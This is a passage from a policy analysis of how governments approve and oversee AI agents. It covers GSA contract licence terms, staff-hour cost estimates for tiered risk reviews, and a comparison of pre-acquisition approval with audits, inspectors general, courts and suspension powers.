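GSA has considered both approaches in drafts of its AI contract clause. Baker Botts, a law firm, says the March 2026 draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The June draft limited the licence to the purposes in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the June wording, an agency with a licence for a drafting agent might have to change its contract before using the agent to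 investigate fraud, which would work somewhat like a new-use trigger. But it would work only if the vendor objected, and vendors usually earn more when customers find new uses.

### What the reviews would cost

Officials already complain that buying AI takes too long. At Veterans Affairs, a contract can take two years to award, and senior leaders told GAO that contract approval alone can take up to a year. They said agencies are no longer buying innovation at that pace.

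But the officials blamed market research and contract approval, and did not single out reviews of AI risk. Dropping a risk review would therefore save only part of the two years. Adding one doesn't have to lengthen the process much if reviewers work while the purchasing office does its own checks.

The staff cost depends mainly on how many agents get a full review. As an invented example, suppose a city's employees build or obtain 500 agents in a year.

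| What the agent can do | Agents | Time for each review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read and summarise | 400 | 10 minutes | 67 |
| Prepare work for a clerk to approve | 80 | 2 hours | 160 |
| Act by itself | 20 | 40 hours | 800 |
| All agents | 500 | | 1,027 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, this is about 60% of one full-time job. Giving all 500 agents the 40-hour review would take nearly 12 full-time staff. The San Francisco City Services Auditor (2025) warned of similar waste in the city's close monitoring of low-risk surveillance tools. San José avoids some of this waste by using risk tiers.

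Reopening approvals for new models adds to the work. If the 20 agents that act by themselves each get six new models a year, and each round of tests takes eight hours, the city needs another 960 hours a year. That almost doubles the total, to slightly more than one full-time job. Automated tests would reduce the hours, though someone would have to write them and read the results.

Agencies may have more trouble finding reviewers than finding money. All five agencies in GAO's review said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials buying a system to spot unusual network activity said the shortage had delayed their work. If a government requires reviews without hiring more people, the few experts it already has will have to do them, and projects will wait.

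Long waits for approval encourage people to bypass it, as FEMA did when it bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract. Some employees already turn to private chatbots. An agency could limit this by answering requests for low-powered agents within a few days. It could also check whether offices with longer waits send more traffic to outside AI services.

Delay also harms the public. If an agent would cut the wait for a benefit decision from eight weeks to four, each month of review leaves that month's applicants waiting four weeks longer than necessary. A reviewer should compare that delay with the number of people the agent might wrongly cut off. Approval forms usually cover wrongful cutoffs but not the harm from delay.

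### What later checks can catch

Some failures are easier to find once an agent is running. The table compares approval with four later checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before acquisition | Excessive powers, missing contract rights, uses that the public would reject | Later changes and unexpected behaviour |
| Audit | Missing approvals, powers beyond the approved ones | Harm between audits |
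| Inspector general | Rule-breaking that an agency ignored or hid | Harm that broke no rule |
| Court | Illegal treatment of someone who can sue | Harm that the victim can't trace to an agent |
| Power to suspend | Harm that is still going on | Harm that nobody has noticed |

Only approval could have prevented the harm to the claimant whose letter went to her old address, by requiring a person to confirm each suspension. An auditor might find the pattern a year later and spare other people the same harm. A court could order the office to pay her, but she would first have to learn that an agent was involved.

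Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited 200 days for the appeals court's decision, even with expert lawyers and an expedited schedule. A tenant without benefits could lose her home in much less time.

Approval is much worse than the later checks at catching gradual change, such as an administrator connecting the permit agent to the payments system months after the vote. Someone auditing the account settings could find this connection in an afternoon.

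The power to suspend an agent acts fastest, provided the agency can manage without that agent. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A benefits office that had let its caseworkers go could face a similar delay, during which the faulty agent would keep deciding claims. Zava advises buyers to keep a "warm fallback", a replacement ready to take over. For a benefits office, that could be a second product or enough caseworkers who still know how to handle a claim.
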